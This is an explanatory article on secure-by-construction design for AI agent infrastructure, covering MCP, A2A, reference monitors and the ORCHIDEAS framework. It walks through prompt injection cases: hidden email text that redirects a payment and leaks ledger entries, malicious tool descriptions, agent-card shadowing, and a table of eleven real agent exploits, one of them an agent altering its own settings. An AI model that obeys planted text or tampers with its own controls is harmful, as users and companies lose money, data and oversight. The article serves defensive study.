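# Secure-by-Construction Design for AI Infrastructure: What the Phrase Means and How It Has Been Applied

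## How networks of AI services work and what can go wrong

Secure-by-construction design means structuring a computer system to rule out particular attacks, instead of relying on checks added later or on every component behaving well. The idea comes from older work on operating systems, programming languages and secure hardware. Developers now apply it to AI infrastructure, which consists of the machines, programs and network connections that language models use to do work for people.

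That infrastructure consists of AI services: models, agents, tools and data stores that other programs call over a network. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) treat an agent as a system of one or more language models connected to memory and tools, and they treat its security as depending on the connections as much as on the parts. They found it hard to define a single boundary around an agent and suggest several nested ones: between sub-agents, around the agents a user controls, and between those agents and unknown agents outside. A trust boundary, in this sense, is a place where a request or data passes from one party's control to another's.

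### One invoice, from the machine upwards

Suppose a company runs an assistant that pays its suppliers. The assistant reads an email containing an invoice for €4,200 and passes the invoice to a document service, run by another firm, which extracts the amount and account number. The assistant then checks the company's ledger service, which records what the company owes and which account each supplier uses. Finally, it calls a payment service.

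The supplier's real account ends in 3391. But someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a few lines to the email in white text on a white background. The lines tell any AI assistant that the supplier has moved to an account ending in 8820, and instruct it to send the open ledger entries to the document service with the invoice.

AI services run on processors, memory, network cards and the accelerators (usually GPUs) that do a language model's arithmetic. Many companies rent this hardware. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical machine into virtual machines so that several customers can share it, and an operating system inside each virtual machine isolates programs from one another. Operators often package the programs in containers and use a system such as Kubernetes to start and restart them across many machines. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so someone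 who controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine on it, however carefully the programs inside were written.

Model-serving software runs on top of this. It loads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) into accelerator memory, takes requests from many users and returns generated text. A model called this way keeps no record of earlier calls, as Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) explain in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*. The agent program has to supply the memory. The program is ordinary code that runs in a loop. It assembles the instructions, the conversation so far and any new material, sends them to the model, checks the reply for a request to use a tool, runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again. So the email that the assistant reads at its first step usually goes back to the model at every later step, including the step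 where the model writes the payment order.

A tool may be a function on the same machine or a remote service. The agent can also be a service. In Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), the engineer Roy Belio describes an agent on Kubernetes as an HTTP service that, like any other, needs an identity, authorisation, encrypted links and an audit trail. The document service in the invoice example has its own hardware, its own serving software and perhaps its own agent, and the company cannot inspect any of them.

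### The two protocols

Many of these calls follow one of two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation calls the application a host. The host opens one client for each server, which is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The client requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema. The host merges the lists from all its servers and makes them available to the model. When the model's output contains a tool call, the host intercepts it, sends it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

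The model only outputs text. Host code turns that text into an action, so other code outside the model could refuse the action before it runs. The Model Context Protocol largely leaves the handling of this step to the developer. Its specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not strictly require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

MCP is very widely used. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes for the version of 28 July 2026, the main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. That version dropped sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client details. It also copies the method and tool name into the HTTP headers, so a gateway can act on them without parsing the message body. Security has lagged behind adoption. Two months before the July release, the US National Security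 Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), found that authorisation was optional in the protocol and that many implementations omitted authentication entirely. The July version tightened the login rules, for example by requiring clients to check which authorisation server issued a login code before redeeming it.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another that a different team or firm may have built. Google launched it in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable specification followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations back it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a public file describing what an agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed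 or waiting for authorisation. Messages pass between the agents during the task, and an artifact is what the task produces. The protocol assumes that the remote agent is opaque, so the caller sees the card and the task's progress but never the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, show MCP and A2A working together in a case similar to the invoice example. A restaurant's agent reads its own stock system through MCP and negotiates an urgent order with suppliers' agents through A2A. The invoice assistant could likewise reach the ledger and the payment service through MCP, and give the extraction job to the document service as an A2A task. The document service would return an artifact containing an amount and an account number, without explaining how it obtained them.

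Both protocols specify the format of messages much more tightly than their content. A tool's input schema can require that an account number be a string of digits, but it can't be used to check whose account it is. Much of what agents send each other is prose, which Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, regard as both essential for agents to take on varied tasks and a source of new threats.

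### Why planted text works

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text converted to numbers, and computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions, the supplier's email and the document service's answer are all in that sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow instructions in some parts than in others, but this learned tendency can fail. Nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in the email from steering the output as a sentence from the developer would.

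Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs built a query by pasting a customer's input into a command, so an attacker could include extra commands in the input. The fix was to send the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as code. A language model has no separate channel for data. It also has to read the email to be useful, so the agent program cannot withhold the email from it.

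In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in data that a model reads, and the model follows the text as an instruction. The MCP maintainers explain in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Wibowo and Polyzos conclude that prompt-level protection can never be complete and needs external checks. A better model may follow fewer planted instructions, but some attacks could still succeed, and an attacker can keep trying.

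Attackers can inject instructions through tool descriptions as well as emails, because the server's author writes the descriptions and they enter the model's input. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which the victim's client had connected to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions alone made the client expose the user's messages. That server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use, so a user who read the description before approving it would have seen nothing wrong. Injected instructions can also spread between agents, because an agent that takes another agent's output as input may act on instructions hidden in it.

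How much harm follows depends on what else the agent can reach. The programmer Simon Willison named the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The Model Context Protocol maintainers add that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session and can't be judged from any single tool. The invoice assistant has all three even though nobody was careless, because its job involves using the ledger, reading suppliers' emails, and sending documents to another firm.

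### What must not happen

Three violations matter in the example:

- The company pays an account that does not belong to the supplier.
- Ledger entries reach someone with no right to see them.
- One service passes itself off as another.

The model can cause a wrong payment by following the planted instructions, but a wrong account number can also arrive without any instructions. If the intruder had replaced the account number printed on the invoice, the document service would have extracted 8820 correctly, and even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have sent the money to the wrong account, because the error was in the data.

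The planted lines make the assistant leak ledger entries through a call it is allowed to make. The assistant is supposed to send files to the document service, so a request with forty ledger entries attached looks much like any other network request. A similar leak has occurred through the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. The NSA reports that users gave tools blanket access to act on their behalf, and that malicious or compromised tools could read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones.

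An attacker can impersonate an agent before any work begins, when the assistant looks up which agent to call. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, describes "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that invoices go to the attacker's machine. A2A lets the publisher sign the card, and a client that checks the signature will detect tampering. The signature shows that the holder of a certain key published the card, but the protocol leaves the client to decide whether that key belongs to a firm the company wants to deal with. Tools can be impersonated too. Some MCP software looks up a tool by name in public registries as well as local ones, so an attacker who registers a similar name can get their own code loaded.

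### Property, policy, mechanism, attacker

Discussions of AI security often run together four things that can fail separately.

A security property is a statement that should hold in every possible run of the system, such as "the company never pays an account that does not belong to the supplier." Nichols and colleagues list the usual types, including confidentiality (which the ledger leak would violate), integrity (which the wrong payment would violate) and authenticity (which the impersonation would violate).

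A policy is an explicit statement of which actions and data flows are allowed. It has to use terms that a program can check, and no program can check whom an account really belongs to. A workable policy might be that the payment service accepts an order only if the account number matches the one on file for that supplier. If the number on file is wrong, the system can follow the policy perfectly and still violate the property the policy is meant to enforce. The policy can also cause delays, because a supplier that really does change banks must wait for someone to update the file.

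A mechanism is the code or hardware that enforces a policy. A reference monitor, for example, checks every security-relevant request against the policy. Some things that look like mechanisms only describe behavior and don't enforce it. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can mark a tool as read-only, and some clients skip the confirmation prompt for tools with that mark, but a dishonest server can apply it to a tool that deletes files. The MCP maintainers call such marks hints, and advise anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a confined environment).

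An attacker model states what the attacker can do, and a security mechanism means little without one. In Belio's test at Red Hat, the policy allowed connections to a group of agents only from that group and from the control software. When Belio tried to connect from a program elsewhere in the same cluster, the network layer cut the connection before any HTTP exchange. The mechanism stopped an unauthorised program on the network, but it would not have stopped the attack by planted email. The invoice assistant is an authorised caller, so its order to pay account 8820 would travel over an encrypted link with a valid identity attached.

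In the invoice example, the attacker can initially only put text into an email. A stronger attacker runs the document service, and can return any account number and keep whatever the assistant sends. An even stronger attacker controls the rented machine, and can read the ledger from memory without sending a message. Comparing the account number with the one on file stops the email's author or a dishonest document service from redirecting the payment, provided that neither can change the file. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the machine that runs the comparison, because that machine is in the trusted base (the parts that must work correctly for the policy to hold) and the attacker can rewrite the comparison.

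## What "secure by construction" claims, and how it differs from similar phrases

A claim that a system is secure by construction means that it stops certain attackers under certain conditions, as the account check in the invoice example does. People who make such claims often leave the conditions out. The phrase comes from "correctness by construction", a way of writing programs that dates from the 1960s and did not originally address attackers.

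### From correct programs to secure ones

Programmers usually write a program first and look for errors afterwards. In *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed that they instead derive the program from its specification and develop the argument for the program's correctness at the same time.

In Dijkstra's example, a producer puts portions of data into a buffer while a consumer, running at the same time, takes them out. The consumer must never take from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduces a variable *n*, sets it to zero when the buffer is empty, and makes every put and take adjust it, so that *n* always equals the number of portions in the buffer. The requirement is then *n* ≥ 0. Putting a portion in preserves this, because *n* ≥ 0 implies *n* + 1 ≥ 0, but taking one out preserves it only when *n* ≥ 1, so only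 the take needs a guard. Dijkstra then derives how the consumer can sleep until the guard allows it to continue, and how to make the test and the removal a single step that the producer can't interrupt.

Dijkstra points out that someone who received only the finished program would have to read all of it to confirm that *n* counts the portions, because any other part might change *n*. This method avoids that work. His later note, *A preliminary investigation into Computer Assisted Programming*, describes the aim as controlling how a program is composed "to prevent bugs from entering the construction".

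The same reasoning applies to the invoice example. If every payment must go to the account on file, only a payment can break the rule, so the guard belongs at the payment service. Planted text can then still influence the rest of the assistant, but it can't redirect money.

The British firm Praxis Critical Systems turned the idea into an industrial process. Anthony Hall, a Praxis engineer, explains in *Correctness by Construction* that the process combines rigorous requirements, formal (mathematical) methods, a systematic approach to architecture, and automated analysis of code written in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language. In 2002 Hall and Roderick Chapman described a commercial system built this way, a certification authority that issues the digital certificates smart cards rely on. The team specified the system's behaviour in Z, a mathematical notation, wrote the most security-critical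 code in SPARK, and used ordinary languages for much of the rest. The system had about 100,000 lines of code, and four faults were found in its first year of use, or 0.04 per thousand lines. Hall reports that Praxis's projects had fewer than 0.1 faults per thousand lines, and that its programmers produced up to around 30 lines a day. Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006), as the firm was by then called, cited fifteen years of use in fields such as aerospace and finance.

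Those defect rates are very low, but a defect rate is the wrong measure for security because an attacker needs only one fault in the right place and will look for it. A program can also match its specification exactly and still be insecure if whoever wrote the specification did not think of the attack.

### The four parts of the claim

A complete claim has the form: system *S* has property *P* against attacker *A*, provided assumptions *T* hold. Written out, with *A* standing for the set of everything the attacker can do, it is

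$$\forall a \in A,\ \forall r \in \mathrm{Runs}(S,a):\quad T(r) \Rightarrow P(r)$$

That is, every run of the system in which the assumptions hold has the property, whatever the attacker does within its powers. Some properties compare two runs, so a claim about them has to cover every pair of runs. Noninterference, for instance, requires that changing a secret input changes nothing an observer can see. Testing covers only some runs and some attacks, so establishing the claim for all of them requires an argument about the system's structure.

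For the invoice assistant, *S* could be the assistant, the ledger, the payment service and the network rules that connect them. *P* could be that every payment goes to the account on file for the supplier, and *A* could be anyone who can write emails to the company or who runs the document service. *T* would then include at least the assumptions that the comparison code is correct, that nobody in *A* can change the account on file, and that the machine running the comparison is sound.

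Leaving out any of the four hides a limit of the claim. Without *S*, a vendor can truthfully describe its payment service as secure by construction while the customer's older accounts program still pays invoices through the bank's website. Without *P*, a reader may assume that the account check also protects the ledger, but the planted email can still cause forty ledger entries to be sent to the document service. Without *A*, a reader may mistake a defence against the author of an email for a defence against the operator of the rented machine.

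The assumptions are the easiest part of the claim to invalidate. If the company later gives the assistant a tool for updating supplier records, an intruder's email can tell the assistant to change the account on file to 8820 and then pay the invoice. The comparison still runs and passes, but the new tool has made one line of *T* false without any change to the payment service's code.

An assumption is also worthless if the attacker can break it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define the trusted base as whatever the attacker cannot influence. Their example is the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that stops the processor from running the contents of a marked region of memory as instructions. A language model in the trusted base can't offer the same guarantee. They consider a reference monitor that correctly denies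 unauthorised requests 99% of the time, and observe that an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers can do better, because they can search for wordings that work. "The model will refuse planted instructions" therefore can't be an item in *T* when *A* includes people who plant instructions.

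### Proof, architecture and good intentions

People use "secure by construction" and its relatives for claims of very different strength.

In its strongest sense, "secure by construction" means that someone has proved the violation cannot happen. *Information Flow Control-by-Construction for an Object-Oriented Language Using Type Modifiers* (Runge, Kittelmann and colleagues, 2022) extends Dijkstra's approach to cover secrecy. Every value carries a security level, such as high for secret or low for public. The programmer starts with an empty method and fills it in step by step, following one of 13 rules each time. The rules reject any step that would put secret data where a low-level observer could read it. One example tests whether a secret signing key matches a public key, then records the result. In both branches of the test, the rules forbid writing to any existing low variable, because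 an observer who read it could work out the result. The paper proves the rules sound, so programs built with them are secure in this sense without a separate analysis afterwards.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example for agents, a small programming language for writing them. Machine-checked theorems cover the interpreter that calls the language model, so every agent written in the language inherits the guarantee. The guaranteed property is a version of noninterference that allows for the model's randomness. It is "termination-insensitive", meaning that it ignores what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes, so even this proved claim covers only the *P* stated in the theorem.

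A weaker use, and probably the most common one in AI infrastructure, is that the interfaces and architecture leave no way to commit the violation. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes an operating system for agents in which one agent can delegate work to another. The kernel, its trusted core, requires the child's maximum permissions to be a subset of the parent's:

$$S_{\max}^{\text{child}} \subseteq S_{\max}^{\text{parent}}$$

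No policy setting can widen the child's limit. Under another rule, combining policies can only narrow what an agent may do, so adding a badly written policy may block useful work but can't grant new permissions. The paper gives a brief argument for the soundness of each rule, which is a good deal more than an assertion but does not establish that the kernel's code performs the subset test correctly.

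In its weakest sense, the phrase means that somebody thought about security early. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* lists what an organisation should settle in the design phase of an AI system, including encryption, network segmentation, staff training, and cameras with 90 days of access logs. RAND doesn't claim that these sensible precautions make any attack impossible. The label "secure by design" is often used more loosely. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses it as the heading for a group of works that includes both an architecture for isolating untrusted data and an environment for testing prompt injection attacks. The architecture might make some attacks impossible, while the testing environment can only show how often attacks succeed.

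One way to tell which claim someone is making is to ask what would refute it. A proof can fail in practice if an assumption is false or the mathematical model doesn't match the real system. An unguarded path would refute a claim about architecture. Even a breach would not refute the claim that a team considered security from the start.

### Secure by design, secure by default and the rest

Governments mostly use "secure by design" to describe a way of running a development organisation. The *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the UK National Cyber Security Centre, ask providers to take ownership of their customers' security, to be transparent and accountable, and to make security a top business priority. The advice covers design, development, deployment, and operation. A few items concern structure, such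 as restricting the actions that an AI component can trigger and using programming languages that reduce or eliminate known classes of vulnerability "where plausible". But the agencies also treat security incidents as inevitable and tell providers to plan for them, which suggests that they do not use "secure by design" to mean that violations cannot occur.

In May 2026, the two agencies and four partners from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) as lead publisher. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) counts it as the third in the series that began with the 2023 guidelines. It is more cautious than its predecessor. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. A company following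 this advice would not yet let the invoice assistant make payments on its own.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, takes a similar view of the phrase in its principles for secure-by-design agentic systems. It asks that people govern agents and remain accountable, that agents have strict limits and fail in planned ways, and that operators can verify what their agents did. It treats human governance as the ultimate objective and assumes that all systems fail. Its demand for strict, purpose-specific permissions could lead to a secure-by-construction design, but a company could also meet much of what it asks for with approval procedures and good logs.

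"Secure by default" is about settings. CISA and NCSC ideally want the most secure setting to be the only option. Where users must configure something, the agencies want the default to be broadly secure against common threats. The 2026 guidance extends the idea to failures, so that an agent in an uncertain situation stops and refers the matter to a person. An administrator can still change a default. If the payment service ships with the account check switched on but a clerk can switch it off, the service is only secure by default.

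Zero trust means verifying each request instead of trusting a program because of its network location or earlier behaviour. It specifies where checks should go, but not what they should look for. The invoice assistant would pass any identity check while carrying out the intruder's order, because it really is the company's assistant.

Defence in depth means using several overlapping controls, on the expectation that any one of them may fail. It is compatible with secure by construction, which rules out violations only while the assumptions in *T* hold. Other layers are still useful in case they don't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend layering for agents to avoid single points of failure, and a gateway is a single point of failure if the whole security argument depends on it.

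Verification after the fact means proving that a finished program is secure, for example that it never leaks a secret. The result can be as strong as deriving the program by sound rules, so the case for construction is largely practical. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (2022) argues that programs written without a proof in mind often have the wrong structure for one, so verifying them later becomes tedious trial and error. It also concedes that strict step-by-step construction is inflexible, and proposes looser rules that let a programmer add a block of several assignments at once.

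### ORCHIDEAS

The most explicit use of the phrase for AI agents comes from *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026), an article on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Ken Huang, who heads the company DistributedApps.ai, calls a system secure by construction when its desired security properties are invariants of its architecture, so that violating one requires deliberately bypassing the structure, not merely forgetting a check. The definition includes a property and a system but no fixed attacker. For threats, Huang refers readers to a companion framework, MAESTRO, which sorts them into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the surrounding network of agents.

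Huang grounds the framework in six engineering disciplines. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 security principles supply rules such as denying access by default. Defence in depth and zero trust have their usual meanings. Capability-based security gives an agent unforgeable tokens for particular actions instead of broad standing permissions. Compositionality requires that secure parts make a secure whole, and Huang regards this as the property that gives "secure by construction" its meaning. Reliability engineering is included so that components fail safely and visibly.

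Nine pillars rest on these, and their initials, rearranged, spell the framework's name. Huang puts them in a design order because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a team that builds runtime checks before settling identity has nothing meaningful to check against.

| Pillar, in design order | What the structure should ensure, according to Huang |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | An agent finds no route to an action outside its permitted bounds |
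| Identity and intent | Authority for one task cannot serve another task |
| Data and memory governance | Data keeps its sensitivity label through summaries and other processing |
| Context | Untrusted text does not become an instruction without explicit authorisation |
| Runtime | An action that avoids the gateway and the tool broker cannot reach its target |
| Human oversight and override | People can intervene in any action |
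| Observability | Every action and decision leaves a trace |
| Evaluation, environment and ecosystem | Each change undergoes tests against the original invariants |
| Scalability | Growth does not silently alter security properties |

The central mechanism is an intent token. When a user starts a task, the software that coordinates the agent creates a token recording the goal, the resources the task may access, the expected kinds of action, a budget and an expiry time. The tool broker, through which all tool calls pass, compares each call with the token and ignores the agent's current reasoning, which an attacker may have corrupted. In the invoice example, a token for "pay this invoice" could cover only one supplier's entry in the ledger, so the broker would refuse to send forty entries to the document service.

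Whether the token stops the wrong payment depends on where the account number comes from. The payment to 8820 fails if the broker takes the number from the company's file, but the token authorises the theft if its creator reads the number off the invoice. Huang uses a classification model to extract a structured version of the goal from the user's words, which makes that model part of the trusted base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects to this kind of design in general, because a policy written by a language model is not guaranteed to grant only the privileges the task needs.

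The context pillar has a more serious gap. Huang states as a structural property that untrusted text has no path to becoming an instruction. But the proposed mechanism is to tag each piece of text with its source and condition the model to respect the tags, and Huang concedes that no language model does so perfectly, so the property is statistical. Any structural protection against planted text comes from the broker, which acts after the model has read the text and perhaps obeyed it.

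Huang's article on ORCHIDEAS does not describe a system built on the framework, an attempt to break one, or any measurement of the controls' overhead or effectiveness. Under the framework's evaluation pillar, adopters are supposed to keep a curated set of attacks and legitimate requests, run it on every change, and use automated attack tools such as Garak and PyRIT. Huang also lists seven properties that define a secure-by-construction agent system, including that authority cannot expand and that actions cannot bypass mediation, and calls each of them achievable. The framework is useful as a list of claims a designer might try to establish, but the article gives no evidence that anyone has established them.

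### Three hard cases

A parameterised query sends a database its command and its values separately. The command, written in SQL, the usual database language, contains a placeholder, and the database works out the command's structure before it uses the caller's value. This is secure by construction in the full sense, but only against callers changing the structure of that query. They can still request details of a supplier that they have no right to see. The claim also assumes that the database works correctly, and it doesn't cover other queries in the program that a developer built by pasting in a caller's text.

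The approach has worked on a large scale against SQL injection, the attack on pasted-together commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and that websites now rarely suffer from it, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. The article warns against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection, because a model has no equivalent of the placeholder. It recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the model can do, and passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the invoice assistant could not order any payments after opening the supplier's email, since suppliers have no right to order payments from the company. A component that had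 not read the email would have to order them.

**A memory-safe program with an "unsafe" block.** Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory, for example by using a piece of memory after releasing it. Some low-level tasks need operations that the compiler can't check, and Rust allows these inside a block marked "unsafe". An error there can corrupt data used elsewhere, so one faulty block can invalidate the guarantee for the whole program. A program with such a block is still memory-safe by construction if the claim lists the block among its assumptions, but not if the developer mentions only that the program is written in Rust. Listing the block adds it and any code it relies on to the trusted base, alongside the compiler, and shows a reviewer which code to check. The language of Runge and colleagues has a similar exception, a "declassify"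 command that deliberately releases secret data, and any claim about a program that uses it has to account for each use.

Suppose all of an agent's tool calls pass through a gateway that checks each one against a policy. This design can support the claim that no call outside the policy takes effect, if the gateway's code is correct and the agent has no other way to reach the tools. The gateway must also make a fresh decision for each call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that keeps relying on permissions granted at start-up, which lets an attacker who later compromises one component exploit an outdated permission. Dijkstra avoided the same kind of error in the buffer example by making the test and the removal a single step.

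### Is a gateway just another check?

The gateway also calls into question Huang's contrast between secure by construction and "bolt-on" security, in which runtime checks are added to a trusting architecture and safety depends on those checks being perfect. Gateways and tool brokers are themselves runtime checks, and Huang calls runtime controls the last line of defence. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) defends enforcement at runtime, yet it draws on Saltzer and Schroeder's principles and zero trust, both of which Huang lists as foundations of secure construction. If the two camps can describe much the same machinery in opposite terms, the contrast may be only rhetoric.

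The objection is right that a secure-by-construction system can rely on runtime checks. Even Rust checks many array accesses while the program runs, and nobody concludes that its memory safety was added as an afterthought. The distinction depends on whether an unchecked path exists. Suppose the company's system has two versions. In one, the assistant holds the bank password, and its code calls the account check before it pays. In the other, only the payment service holds the password, and the bank accepts orders from nowhere else. The code that compares account numbers may be identical in both. If a developer adds a feature for urgent payments and forgets the check, the first version sends the money unchecked. In the second, the new feature has to go through the payment service, which runs the check, and any attempt to pay through the bank directly fails.

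The second version saves reviewers work, as Dijkstra described. To trust the first, a reviewer has to read every part of the assistant, and reread it after every change, looking for another way to make a payment. To trust the second, the reviewer only has to examine the payment service and establish who holds the password. The difference can be tested by trying to make a payment without the check.

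The reply concerns only whether the check runs, so it settles less than some people who use it think. A gateway that every call must pass through can still apply a bad policy or contain a bug, and if it uses a language model to judge each call, it inherits the model's error rate. Huang's complaint that checks are never perfect applies to such a gateway as much as to any other check.

It can also be hard to find a place in the system that every path crosses. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcing policy at the level of tool calls can leave gaps. An agent that operates a web browser acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. One system they discuss, ceLLMate, enforces its rules on the messages the browser sends to websites, since any sequence of clicks that affects a site must produce such a message. Huang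 describes a failure that can occur even when every call the agent makes goes through the broker. An agent that is forbidden to send external email calls a permitted tool, which triggers an automatic notification that sends the email. Huang proposes writing the policy in terms of effects instead of individual calls, which requires the policy's author to know what each tool can trigger.

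## Checking every action outside the model

The idea of a check that every path must cross predates AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's need to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run programs. The invoice assistant is in a similar position to that user once it has read the planted email.

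### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user may do. The panel pictured this list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. The invoice assistant's row might have "read" under the ledger, "submit an order" under the payment service, and nothing under the bank.

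The monitor must run on every request, and the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it always runs and always decides correctly. Anderson adds that if designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small.

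Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print something, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every request. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

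The panel did not think failed break-ins would have proved much either. Testers who get in have found a flaw, but failing to get in doesn't show whether the system is secure.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles, several of which help to meet Anderson's conditions. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants access will usually block someone, who then complains, but a mistake in a rule that forbids access may go unnoticed because it lets people through. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small, because normal use never exercises improper access paths and only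 a line-by-line inspection is likely to find them.

Two other principles have become important for agents. *Least common mechanism* means sharing as little machinery as possible between users, since any shared part may carry information from one user to another. *Psychological acceptability* means that people should be able to say what they want to protect in terms close to their own. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that people will make errors if they have to translate it into a very different language.

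### The trusted base

A reference monitor can't enforce anything without an operating system to run on, a policy that somebody wrote, and other software that stops programs from bypassing it. All of these belong to the trusted base, where "trusted" means that security depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor in the trusted base, and leaves out the model and most tools. A tool belongs in the trusted base only if enforcement depends on part of it, as with the payment service in the invoice example. The monitor may have several parts, such as a tool gateway and a filter on outgoing network traffic, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action.

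The size of the trusted base matters because one fault anywhere in it may be enough for an attacker. Praxis's certification authority had 0.04 faults per thousand lines, far fewer than ordinary code. Even at that rate, a trusted base of 250,000 lines would contain about ten faults, while one of 2,000 lines would have roughly a 92% chance of containing none, if faults occur independently.

### Why the model stays outside it

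The argument of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from the fact that an attacker can control some of what an agent reads, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool, without breaking into anything or having access to the model's internals.

The next premise is that training does not make a model reliably resist such material. Researchers repeatedly broke the defences that others had built into image-recognition models, and attackers keep defeating those in language models without much extra effort. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences of this kind, but the argument requires only that nobody can put an upper limit on how often an attacker who adapts to a model will succeed. Without that limit, a security claim can't rely on the model, even if some future model happens to resist every attack.

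The paper therefore treats the model as untrusted, without assuming either that it is well-behaved or that it is misaligned or contains a backdoor. The model's output does no damage until other code acts on it by opening a file, running a command, sending something over the network or saving data that will affect later runs. The paper calls the interfaces through which this happens the action boundary. Operating systems have confined untrusted programs at a similar boundary for decades by checking their requests to the kernel.

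The policy therefore has to apply at the action boundary, in code that the model can't influence. An authorised person sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. If the monitor blocks a forbidden action, no violation has occurred, regardless of why the model proposed it. The monitor also has to withstand the model itself, just as a kernel has to withstand any request from a hostile program.

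### Eleven attacks

As evidence, the paper analyses eleven attacks on real agents and tools and names the security principles each one violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, meaning that data reached somewhere it should not have or untrusted content influenced something it should not have. The table lists the other principles. "Human weak link" covers designs that fail to allow for human mistakes, such as approving something harmful.

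| Attack | What the attacker achieved | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Private data left through a link that the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | The agent's files became public on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, secret leaks | Passwords and keys reached an outside server | Least privilege |
| Cursor (AgentFlayer) | Project secrets and cloud credentials leaked | Least privilege |
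| Claude Code | Keys leaked through domain-name lookups | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | An agent ran commands from a web page | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT Operator | Personal data left a site where the user was logged in | Human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | Later conversations went to an outside server | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent changed its own settings and ran the attacker's code | Tamper resistance |
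| DeepSeek | The attacker took over an account | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A tool's output controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation |

That makes six violations of least privilege, three of complete mediation, and two each of tamper resistance and human weak link. The totals in the paper's discussion are slightly higher because they include a violation of least privilege for SpAIware and violations of complete mediation and tamper resistance for AgentFlayer. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each failure is.

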